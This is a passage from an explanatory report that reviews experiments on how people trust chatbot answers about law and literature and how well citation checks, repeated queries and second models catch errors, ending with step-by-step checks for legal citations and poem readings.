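Agreement between *different* models is a more promising signal, although they tend to make the same mistakes. When Demir accepted Gemini 3.8 Flash's choice of holding only if pplx-decider made the same choice, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, all of them cases where both models chose the same wrong holding. But the share of questions sent to a person for review even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

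## Experiments on how readers judge fluent answers

Chatbots state many of their errors without hedging or giving a low confidence score, so readers have to catch these themselves. To test how well people do this, researchers ask them questions they can't easily answer, show them a model's answer and record whether they adopt it.

### What people learn from five conversations

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from experience how far to trust a chatbot. Participants answered 30 hard two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They got about half right, no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an adviser in a messaging window, and answered each one again. The adviser was a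 language model, and the researchers had told it which answer to argue for.

In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. Some groups learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback. The table shows how many people ended up agreeing with the adviser on the fifth question.

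| Fifth question | Feedback? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant was unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant was unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant was sure, and right (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Participant was sure, and right (experiment 3) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

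Without feedback, people were as likely to follow an adviser that had just given four wrong answers as one that had given four right ones. The gap between 48% and 38% in the last row could be due to chance. With feedback, they could tell the two apart, but imperfectly. In the first experiment, 61% sided with the adviser even after seeing it get every previous question wrong. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, because they were so unsure of their first answers.

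The third experiment was the hardest test of the adviser's influence, because participants already had the right answer, with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser always argued for the wrong one. The 67% in the table are therefore people whom a previously reliable adviser talked out of a correct belief. Without feedback, 38% were talked out of it. Learning that an adviser has a good record is useful on average, but here it seems to have made people easier to mislead the one time the adviser was wrong.

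The argument mattered as well as the record. Some participants in the third experiment got only a one-line message from "the LLM Assistant" stating which answer was correct, with no reasons and no chance to reply. On the last question, 17% of them switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

Prior knowledge gave some protection. Pooling the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that for people who were 90% confident in their own answer, a model arguing for the truth was about 17 percentage points more likely to succeed than one arguing for a falsehood. For people who were 50% confident, the difference was about one point. Someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar area of law is probably closer to the second group. Confidence is also a weak safeguard, since 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Self-rated expertise did not help people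 resist the adviser, but those who enjoy effortful thinking resisted slightly better.

The fourth experiment compared a model with human advisers, who were other participants arguing for an assigned answer. People ended up agreeing with the model in 83% of conversations and with the human in 65%. These figures include conversations where the adviser agreed with the participant from the start, so they are not comparable with the table. In first conversations where the adviser and participant disagreed, the model persuaded the participant 83% of the time and the human 50%. People trusted the model before it had any track record, and lost trust mainly when they learned of its errors.

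This does not show that people would prefer a chatbot to a lawyer. A competent solicitor discussing a lease would be a stronger rival to the model than these human advisers, who often knew no more than the people they were advising and whose typical message was about a quarter as long as the model's. Even when arguing for the right answer, the advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, against about 5% for the model.

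### Why legal and literary questions give so little feedback

The feedback in these experiments was immediate, clear and complete. Jones and colleagues point out that real-world feedback is often late, mixed up with other causes or absent, and that people mostly consult chatbots about things they don't know.

Legal advice has all these problems. A tenant who reads, wrongly, that she has no claim will probably drop the matter and never find out that she had one. A mistake in a will may surface only after the person who wrote it has died. Someone who loses in court can't easily tell whether the advice, the evidence or the judge was at fault. Lawyers who cited invented cases in court filings did get clear feedback, but from a judge, after the filing. The survey of Indian law students suggested, but could not establish, that feedback may also change habits.

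Readers get even less feedback on interpretations of literature. A teacher may give an essay a low mark without saying that the reason was the chatbot's misreading of the second stanza, and another teacher might have liked the essay. Quotations and plot details are the exception, since anyone with the book can check them.

Applying the results to law and literature is an inference, since no participant asked about a legal or literary text. Most participants were psychology students with no reward for being right, and a person facing eviction has far more reason to think carefully. The researchers also told the models to argue for false answers as persuasively as possible, whereas an ordinary chatbot's errors are usually accidental and may come with weaker arguments. The comparison between groups with and without feedback is therefore more likely to carry over than the percentages.

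### Advice from a lawyer and advice from a model

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) wrote 18 problems about traffic, planning and property law, inspired by questions on a British legal-advice forum. They got one short answer to each problem from ChatGPT and another from a UK lawyer. In the first experiment, 100 adults in the UK each read nine ChatGPT answers and nine lawyer answers, and rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

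| Group | Model's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know who wrote each answer | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Knew who wrote each answer | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Did not know (repeat with 78 new people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People who did not know the source of the advice preferred the model's, but by only half a point on a nine-point scale, and by a quarter of a point when the experiment was repeated. The high ratings for both kinds of advice matter more, because most of these readers presumably had no good way to tell whether any of it was correct.

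People who knew the source of the advice rated the model's advice no lower than people who didn't. The gap closed because the group that knew rated the lawyers' advice more highly, which may partly reflect a feeling that they ought to trust a lawyer.

In a third experiment, 110 people judged whether a model or a lawyer had written each answer. Given one of each, they would rank the lawyer's as more lawyer-like 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. So people can tell the difference slightly, but far too unreliably for their judgment to serve as a safeguard.

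Schneiders and colleagues could not establish why people preferred the model. Its answers were shorter, averaging 124 words compared with the lawyers' 170, but harder to read by a standard measure. They suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. Three of the model's 18 answers opened with words such as "As a lawyer", which may also have contributed. The researchers removed these words only for the third experiment.

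The study did not check whether the advice was accurate, so it can't show whether preferring the model was a mistake. Two of the published examples give some reason for concern. In one, a council had rejected a homeowner's coloured metal fence and demanded plain timber. The lawyer replied that the planning rules limit a fence's height, not its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. The model's advice was to comply with the council and consult a specialist. If the lawyer was right, a homeowner who followed the model's advice might have given up a fence they were free to build.

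In the other example, someone asked about a ticket under "the Road Traffic Offenses law". The model repeated that name as if it were correct. The lawyer inferred that the ticket was probably issued under the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and explained what that Act prohibits. A lay reader might well find the model's answer more reassuring because it accepts the question as asked.

### Longer explanations and better-placed hedges

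A change in presentation can make people believe an answer more without making them better at judging whether it is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured the two effects separately in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 people answers to exam-style or trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

People who read the models' usual explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC, the measure of separation described earlier, was about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so they contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations did not convey.

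Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length and hedging of the model's explanations. Long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, made people more confident than short ones of about 24 to 34 words. The extra text did not help people spot errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

Hedges that matched the model's internal confidence helped readers judge answers more than length did. People believed an answer less when it began "I am not sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's probabilities, people's beliefs were closer to the truth and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, since knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell them which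 one is right. These results come from older models.

Newer displays of uncertainty can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking uncertainty in individual words, in relationships within an answer, and in the answer as a whole. Marking words made people agree with the AI more but no better at detecting errors. Marking relationships led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, perhaps because they treated the display as a substitute for checking.

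### Sources that people open

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of explanations and source links. In their main experiment, 308 people each answered eight hard yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional assistant that was right half the time. Its replies included an explanation, clickable sources, both, or neither.

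Explanations made people more likely to follow the assistant whether it was right or wrong. How this affects their accuracy depends on how often the assistant is right. In a hypothetical set of yes-or-no questions, suppose explanations raise acceptance from 70% to 80% for right and wrong answers alike. If the assistant is right half the time, people are still right 50% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, their accuracy rises from 66% to 74%, but they also accept eight wrong answers per 100 questions instead of seven. Explanations can therefore improve overall accuracy even though people catch fewer of the assistant's errors.

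Sources had a better effect than explanations. They increased reliance on right answers, though by less, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Contradictions within an explanation also made people less likely to accept a wrong answer.

A smaller study by the same team shows how this happens. Sixteen people thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer questions. In one reply, ChatGPT stated that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, and also that each city had hosted twice. Participants who noticed such contradictions asked further questions. In 11 cases across the study, participants reached the right answer after ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in seven of these they had checked sources. But in four of the 30 cases where participants checked sources, they still accepted a wrong answer.

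Asking ChatGPT for more explanation helped much less. Participants repeated their tasks after seeing suggestions such as asking it for a step-by-step explanation or for reasons it might be wrong. They gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Someone who keeps questioning a chatbot about a contract may likewise become more certain without learning whether the answer is right.

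The sources in these experiments supported or contradicted simple facts. Legal sources can be harder to interpret, as with the overruling decision in *Lopez*, so they probably help lay readers of legal answers less. None of these experiments measured that difference.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) asked people to check AI-generated answers with known errors, using either the full source document, passages that a search tool had picked from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People worked faster with the passages than with the full document, and about as well. They also worked quickly with the model's explanation, but they relied on it too much and their accuracy fell, and long answers could make this worse.

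### Law students with two kinds of tool

Most lay readers in these experiments could do little with a doubtful answer except accept or reject it, but people with legal training can correct one. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues tested how well law students do this in a randomised trial. According to Michigan Law (2025), 127 students completed six realistic assignments, such as writing to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint. Each student did two without AI, two with Vincent AI (a legal tool with retrieval) and two with o1-preview (a reasoning model that had no legal database).

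LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve Work Quality and Efficiency* (2025) reports that both AI tools tested substantially improved the quality of the work in four of the six assignments and saved time on nearly all of them. Minnesota Law's *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Trusted to Get the Work Done?* puts the productivity gains at 34% to 140%. An earlier trial with GPT-4, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found similarly large gains in speed but only slight and inconsistent gains in quality.

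According to a summary in AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), the reasoning model, o1-preview, deepened the legal analysis but introduced new hallucinations, while students with the retrieval tool, Vincent, produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI. Minnesota Law writes that Vincent "drove down" hallucinations, which is consistent with the summary if the comparison is with o1-preview.

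The graders assessed finished work, so students with at least a year of legal training had missed the new hallucinations. The improvements included clarity, organisation and professionalism, but the results for accuracy were mixed. A supervising lawyer might therefore receive a memo that is better written and better argued than usual but contains a false statement the student would not have made alone.

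The trial is good evidence that people with legal training can benefit from a fallible tool, but we can infer little from it about a tenant without that training. Both tools are from 2024, so the exact gains and error rates are out of date.

### What people say they trust

Surveys can reach far more people than experiments, but they rely on people's own reports of their trust. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 about several sources of information for *Large Language Models in the UK*. On legal matters, 69.0% said they trusted chatbots to give accurate information at least somewhat, including 18.7% who trusted them very much. Experts, online search, and friends and family scored higher than chatbots, while newspapers, television and social media scored lower.

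Each person answered questions on only two of the six topics, so roughly 670 people rated legal information. The sample matched the UK population in age, gender and region, but everyone had volunteered for an online research panel. These volunteers are probably more used to chatbots than average, and regular users were much more likely to trust chatbots. Trust may therefore be lower in the UK population than in this sample.

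*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli et al., 2026) cites less favourable surveys from Germany and the Netherlands, in which people considered AI in the legal system particularly risky and seldom approved of it. However, at least one of those surveys asked about AI deciding legal cases, and a person can reasonably oppose that but trust a chatbot to explain a parking fine.

Stated trust is also a poor measure of what people do. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who had watched the adviser fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% took its side on the next question. *PaperTrail* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for its interface, which shows the evidence for each claim in an answer about research papers. The interface lowered people's trust in the model but did not significantly change how much they relied on it. The study was small,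 so it could have missed a modest change.

Cost and convenience may explain part of the difference. Enock and Margetts suggest that people may choose a source that is easy to reach and that they trust enough, even if they trust another source more.

Bad experiences with chatbots do not always reduce trust. Ryser and colleagues asked users how hallucinations had affected their trust, and 49% reported no change, 20% a small loss and 31% a significant one. The 49% does not measure over-reliance, because users who were already cautious may have had no reason to lower their trust.

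### Rejecting good answers

Over-reliance was more common than under-reliance in the think-aloud study by Kim and colleagues. Participants accepted ChatGPT's first answer in nine of the 13 cases where it was wrong, and rejected it in one of the 34 cases where it was right. The difference is large, though the number of cases is small.

People rejected good advice more often when it contradicted something they felt sure of. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants were usually very confident about the last question. When they were wrong and the model argued for the right answer, 22% did not accept it, compared with 35% when the adviser was human. The feedback that protects people from a bad adviser may also make them dismiss that adviser's correct answers, though the experiment did not isolate this effect.

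Overruling a model is risky for someone who knows little about the subject. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people gave a different answer from the model's 18% of the time. In those cases, people were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. The model was right about 50% of the time overall, so people had some sense of which answers to doubt. A reader who doubts a model's legal answer would do better to look up the rule than to guess.

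Experiments probably underestimate how often people rely too little on language models, because every participant has agreed to read the model's answers. They leave out people who won't consult a chatbot at all, or who give up after one bad experience. One respondent to Ryser and colleagues' survey had often used ChatGPT to summarise texts, but wondered whether to stop using it altogether after seeing an example of a hallucination. If those summaries had mostly been sound, the respondent would save more time by continuing to use ChatGPT and checking it occasionally than by stopping.

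How much someone loses by rejecting a chatbot's advice also depends on the alternative. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) reports that the number of people bringing US federal civil cases without a lawyer has risen more than 50% above earlier averages since ChatGPT's release, though the timing doesn't prove chatbots caused the rise. Many people without a lawyer would otherwise rely on a friend, an unqualified adviser or their own guess. Some immigrants who took unverified advice from nonlawyers have missed deadlines or faced deportation. For people without a lawyer, an imperfect answer that names the right form and deadline could be worth having, provided they confirm both with the court or agency.

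## How well methods of checking work

A tenant who confirms a filing deadline with the court should find out if it is wrong. Other checks are less dependable, and most people use them without knowing how often they fail. *Recall* is the share of real errors that a check finds, which is *d* in the earlier rule for when to check. *Precision* is the share of its alarms that are real errors. The earlier rule left out false alarms, but automated checks can raise a great many, and each one takes time to clear.

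### A test with planted errors

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark for citation checkers alongside their experiment on ChatGPT. It has 1,300 short texts containing 4,499 citations, and 1,107 of the citations have an error. A thousand of the texts are excerpts from appeal briefs that US lawyers filed between 2012 and 2021. The team planted the five kinds of false citation described earlier in half of these excerpts. The other 300 texts are older models' statements of what a case decided, and only 42 of those statements were correct.

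Five models had to list every faulty passage. Each did this once without tools and once as an *agent*, meaning it could take up to 30 steps, such as looking up a citation in CourtListener, searching the web or reading an opinion. The team also tested Claude Code, a commercial agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8. All scores come from 390 texts the team had set aside for testing.

| | GPT-5 as an agent | Claude Code |
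|---|---|---|
| Recall, all errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Non-existent case | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched name | 100% | 83.8% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 | 55.0% | 68.8% |

Without tools, GPT-5's recall was 58.2%. Tools raised recall for all five models but lowered precision for three, so searching also led those three to doubt more sound citations.

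The scores count flagged passages, not citations or whole excerpts, so one citation can receive several flags, for its name, its page number, its quotation and the claim it supports. A flag is correct if it contains the faulty passage or is part of it.

F1 combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) in one score that is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

The paper's abstract gives GPT-5's recall and F1 but not its precision. Rearranging the formula recovers it:

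*P* = F1 × *R* ÷ (2 × *R* − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 ÷ (1.688 − 0.550) = 0.41

About three in five of GPT-5's alarms were false. The published percentages are consistent with a test set containing 314 errors, of which GPT-5 found 265 while raising about 385 false alarms.

The perfect score on non-existent cases probably overstates how well the method would catch a chatbot's inventions, because the test's fake citations named series of law reports that don't exist, whereas a chatbot's usually name a real series. Real briefs are also much longer than the test excerpts. The median excerpt had two citations, while the longest brief in the collection had over 1,000. Even on the excerpts, running out of steps accounted for 37% of the errors GPT-5 missed.

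### False alarms when errors are rare

About 23% of the citations in the test set had an error. A brief that a careful lawyer has already reviewed should have far fewer, and then precision falls even if the checker works exactly as well as before. If *e* is the share of citations with an error and *f* is the number of false alarms per sound citation, then:

precision = *e* × *R* ÷ (*e* × *R* + (1 − *e*) × *f*)

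The test set had roughly 1,035 sound citations, which makes *f* about 0.37 for GPT-5 and 0.06 for Claude Code. The table applies these figures to 1,000 citations.

| Citations with an error | GPT-5: errors found | GPT-5: false alarms | GPT-5: precision | Claude Code: errors found | Claude Code: false alarms | Claude Code: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 233 (as in the test) | 197 | 285 | 41% | 146 | 46 | 76% |
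| 100 | 84 | 334 | 20% | 63 | 54 | 54% |
| 50 | 42 | 353 | 11% | 31 | 57 | 36% |
| 10 | 8 | 368 | 2% | 6 | 59 | 10% |

(These are estimates. They assume that false alarms stay equally common among sound citations, and that the test set is a typical 30% of the whole benchmark.)

If 1,000 citations contained 50 errors, someone using GPT-5 would have to check nearly 400 alarms to find 42 of the errors. Claude Code would find 31, with about 300 fewer false alarms. A lawyer facing sanctions might still prefer GPT-5, but reading every cited case may not take much longer than checking its alarms. A lawyer can't choose between them by F1 score because it gives missed errors and false alarms roughly equal weight, and a court would not.

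### Cases that a free search can't find

Some of the false alarms are due to limited access to case law. US court opinions are public, but the federal courts' system charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 per search. CourtListener is free but incomplete, and it could not find 132 of the genuine citations in the test set. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these as false, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code about 11%.

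One of these citations was to *Walters v. Benedict College*, an unpublished 2006 decision with only a Westlaw number. GPT-5 found nothing in CourtListener, so it searched the web, found a court document that cited the case under the same number, and correctly concluded that the case was real. A person without a Westlaw subscription can do the same. If a free database has no record of a case, that is only weak evidence that the case is fake, and a reason to search elsewhere.

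Page references are harder to check for free, because many page numbers appear only in commercial databases. About a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text, which helps explain the low recall for wrong pages. A free search on CourtListener can confirm that a case exists and what it says, but not whether a later court has overruled it. Canada has fewer of these problems, since the free site CanLII carries judgments from all Canadian courts.

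### Giving the model the source

A user can avoid the search problem by pasting the source into the chat and asking whether it supports the claim. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested this with 14 model configurations and about 2,750 citations from court opinions and briefs. Verma left some citations as the lawyer or judge wrote them, and in others substituted a different case or changed only the page number. Verma then gave the model the text of the cited page.

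The models caught 93% to 100% of the substitutions when the new case came from an unrelated document. When only the page had changed, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% of those in briefs. A page from the right case usually discusses the right subject, and the models often accepted that as support.

In one example, a court had quoted an earlier case for the idea that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the page number so that it led to a passage about casino competition in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page explicitly made the point about context. It made a similar assertion in about two-thirds of its misses, so a model's explanation of why a source supports a claim can't replace seeing the source's own words.

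Most of the wrong-page citations contained a quotation. When GPT-5 missed one of these, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time, so a text search would have caught nearly all of those errors in seconds, without any legal knowledge.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt, instructing the models to check quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic. This raised the share of wrong pages that the models caught by 7 to 36 percentage points, but also raised the share of sound citations they rejected by 1 to 25 points. Three legal analysts who judged a sample agreed with the expected answers only 84% to 88% of the time, so some of the models' apparent misses may be citations that do support the claim.

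Models are better at noticing when a source contradicts a claim than when it doesn't address the claim at all. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models full opinions from New York's highest court and 3,396 claims about them. Overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 97%. The models accepted 4.3% of the claims that the opinion contradicted, but 15.4% of those it didn't address. They did worst on claims that the court had relied on a precedent the opinion never cites. Among contradicted claims, the hardest to catch were those that attributed the majority's view to a dissenting judge, or the reverse.

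A few of these errors are debatable. One claim described a case as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion cited the statute only by number, so the answer key listed the claim as unsupported, although the statute does define that offence. A lawyer might reasonably accept the claim. But filling gaps from general knowledge in this way is dangerous when the model's knowledge is wrong or out of date.

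### Asking the same model again

Repeating a question works best for catching errors that vary between attempts, as invented references often do. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten models on requests to list academic papers in engineering, medicine, climate science and AI without searching, giving each model every request three times. Titles that appeared in only one of the three lists matched a real publication 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for titles that appeared at least twice.

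The first figure is probably too low, since many of the unmatched titles closely resembled real papers. A real but obscure source can also fail this test, because a model may recall it only once. The study didn't cover law. Looking up a case takes less effort than asking a model for it three times, so repeating the question is more useful for deciding which items in a long list to look up first.

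Getting the same answer twice is much weaker evidence of what a source says than looking it up. The 300 statements of holdings in the Princeton benchmark came from an earlier study by Matthew Dahl and colleagues, who asked for each answer twice and treated a mismatch as a sign of error. The two answers matched for 115 statements. Liu and colleagues looked up all the cases and found that only 42 of the 300 statements were right, so at least 73 of the 115 matching answers (63%) were wrong. The models are old, but the result shows why agreement can't replace looking up the source. Disagreement is more informative, as when Blair-Stanek and Van Durme got different winners for the same legal dispute.

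Asking a model about the opposite claim can expose an error that repeating the question would miss. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If a model accepts both, a user can see the contradiction without knowing the answer, but the user can't distinguish a model that accepts only the false claim from one that accepts only the true claim. A tenant could open two new chats and ask in one whether a landlord may keep a deposit for late rent, and in the other whether the landlord must return it in that case. If both answers are yes, the tenant needs to read the statute, though even consistent answers may rest on a repealed law.

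Purushothama and colleagues found that wording a question about a clause's meaning the opposite way can change a model's verdict simply because the model handles "not" badly. A neutral question, such as "What happens to the deposit if rent is late?", avoids the negative and doesn't suggest a preferred answer.

There is little evidence that asking for the strongest contrary reading works, since none of these studies measured how often it exposes an error. In the think-aloud study described earlier, asking ChatGPT for more explanation or for reasons it might be wrong rarely changed anyone's answer. Asking for a contrary reading is most useful if the user also asks for the exact words behind it, since those are easy to look up.

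### Asking a second model

A second model helps to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's. Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept only 1% of them, and the second model would catch nine-tenths of the first one's errors. Gorbett and colleagues give the general formula, in which *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors:

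share of false claims both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Tests of 15 openly available models found an average correlation of about 0.25 between their errors. If two models each err on 10% of questions, both will be wrong on 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.09 = 3.25% of them. The second model would then catch about two-thirds of the first one's errors, instead of the nine-tenths it would catch if their errors were independent. That is still useful for a check that takes a minute. But a reader may trust the remaining errors more than before, because two models have now endorsed them.

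Models share errors partly because they have learned from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies made them.

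Choosing a model from another company therefore helps less than you might expect. In the Colombian test, Manrique and colleagues found that Claude Opus answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet. Gorbett and colleagues estimated each model's verdicts from its internal activity. They found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but had little consistent effect on how many false claims both models accepted. A weak second model can also make enough errors of its own to cancel the benefit of using a different model.

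Comparing answers from different models seems to work better for catching invented references, because models rarely invent the same one. In Naser's test, only 16.5% of the titles listed by a single model matched a real publication, compared with 95.6% of those listed by three or more. Comparing models also works fairly well when they are given the source. Only eight of the 3,396 claims in the New York test fooled all seven models.

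Demir and Canbaz suggest majority voting on that basis, but their figures give it little support. At least four of the seven models were wrong on 4.65% of the claims, so a vote would have been right about 95% of the time, compared with 97% for the best model alone. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models answered 98.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but a user would not have known which model to believe. When two models disagree, it is best to check the source, because a vote can discard the right answer.

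### An order of checks for a legal answer

Of these checks, only opening the source can catch every kind of false citation, but whether it does depends on how the reader uses the source. These steps start with the quickest, so a citation that fails early takes little time to check.

1. The source exists. Search for the citation and then for the names, in more than one database.
2. It is the one named. Compare the parties, court and year with those in the answer.
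3. The quotation is exact. Search the text for four or five consecutive words, since a bracket or line break can defeat a longer search.
4. It supports the claim. Read enough to learn what the court decided, and make sure that the passage isn't from a dissent or a summary of one side's argument.
5. It is still in force. For a statute, use the current official version. For a case, look for later decisions that discuss it, or use the warning system in Westlaw or Lexis, which many US law libraries let the public use free.
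6. It governs this place. Find out whether the court or legislature has authority over the dispute.

Suppose a shop owner is being sued, and a chatbot tells her that her lawyer must supervise how the shop preserves its emails. As support, it cites *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, 217 F.R.D. 309, 322 (S.D.N.Y. 2003), with the quotation "The duty to supervise is nondelegable." The citation and quotation come from a real court filing that Verma reproduces.

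The first two checks succeed because the case exists and its name, court and year match the citation. The third fails because the quoted words appear nowhere in the opinion. The fourth fails because the 2003 decision is mainly about who should pay for recovering old emails from backup tapes, a related subject, and doesn't establish the lawyer's duty.

The claim might still be right, because a 2004 decision in the same lawsuit does discuss a lawyer's duty to monitor how a client preserves evidence. The owner would have to start again with that decision and apply the last two checks to it. The federal rules on lost electronic evidence changed in 2015, so she would need to see how later courts have treated the decision. It also comes from a federal trial court in New York, whose decisions don't bind other courts. If she is being sued in an Ohio state court, she needs Ohio law. She now knows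 not to repeat the quotation and has a precise question for her lawyer.

These checks can't show what the answer left out. Looking for a missing exception or a later case requires researching the subject itself, starting with a recent guide from a court, a legal aid group or a law library.

### An order of checks for a reading of a passage

There seems to be no benchmark comparable to the Princeton one for literary interpretation, so the success rates of these checks are unknown. Most of these checks require only the text.

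1. The premise. Work out what the question assumed, and whether the text bears it out.
2. The quotation. Find the exact words and read a few lines on either side.
3. Its place in the work. Note who is speaking, to whom, and what has happened so far.
4. Rival readings. Look for the lines that fit the interpretation worst, and see whether another reading explains them better.

A student might ask a language model, "Why does Robert Frost argue in 'Mending Wall' that good fences make good neighbours?" The model could plausibly answer that the poem celebrates boundaries, and quote "Good fences make good neighbors" as its message.

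The question assumes that the poem argues for fences, which is doubtful, since it opens with "Something there is that doesn't love a wall". The answer quotes "Good fences make good neighbours" accurately but treats one character's saying as the poem's conclusion. The line appears twice, so a search for the words alone would seem to confirm the answer, but the neighbour says it both times. The speaker is sceptical, and would want to know what he was "walling in or walling out" before building a wall.

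The fourth check makes it less certain that the poem is against walls. The speaker tells his neighbour when it is time to mend the wall, and he has repaired it himself after hunters damaged it. The neighbour's saying is also the last line of the poem. The student can use lines from the poem to defend the reading that Frost is mocking the neighbour, or the reading that the speaker values the yearly ritual more than he admits, but not the claim that Frost simply recommends fences.

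### When checking costs as much as doing the work

Some answers take as long to check as to work out without a chatbot. Examples include a supposedly complete list of cases, a prediction of how a court would interpret a disputed clause, and a long summary of a novel if the reader has to reread the novel to trust it. The chatbot can still suggest search terms, possible sources and counterarguments, but its conclusion saves no time.

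Lawyers may also have to check their opponents' filings. Verma describes *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which a lawyer filed invented citations in a California appeals court. The court refused to order that lawyer to pay the other side, because the opposing lawyers had not alerted it to the citations and had apparently noticed them only after the court raised the problem.

A person without legal training who can't do the last three checks should ask a lawyer if a mistake could mean losing their home, their liberty, their immigration status, custody of a child or more money than they can afford. They should also ask one before signing away a right or letting a deadline pass because a chatbot said they had no claim. Legal aid groups and court help desks can answer some of these questions for free. The person can save time by bringing the sources they have already opened and asking about the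 one point still in doubt.

It's worth asking a teacher or scholar about a literary interpretation when it depends on a language the reader doesn't know, an old sense of a word, a difference between editions, or a claim about what critics generally think, because the reader can't settle those questions from the text alone.
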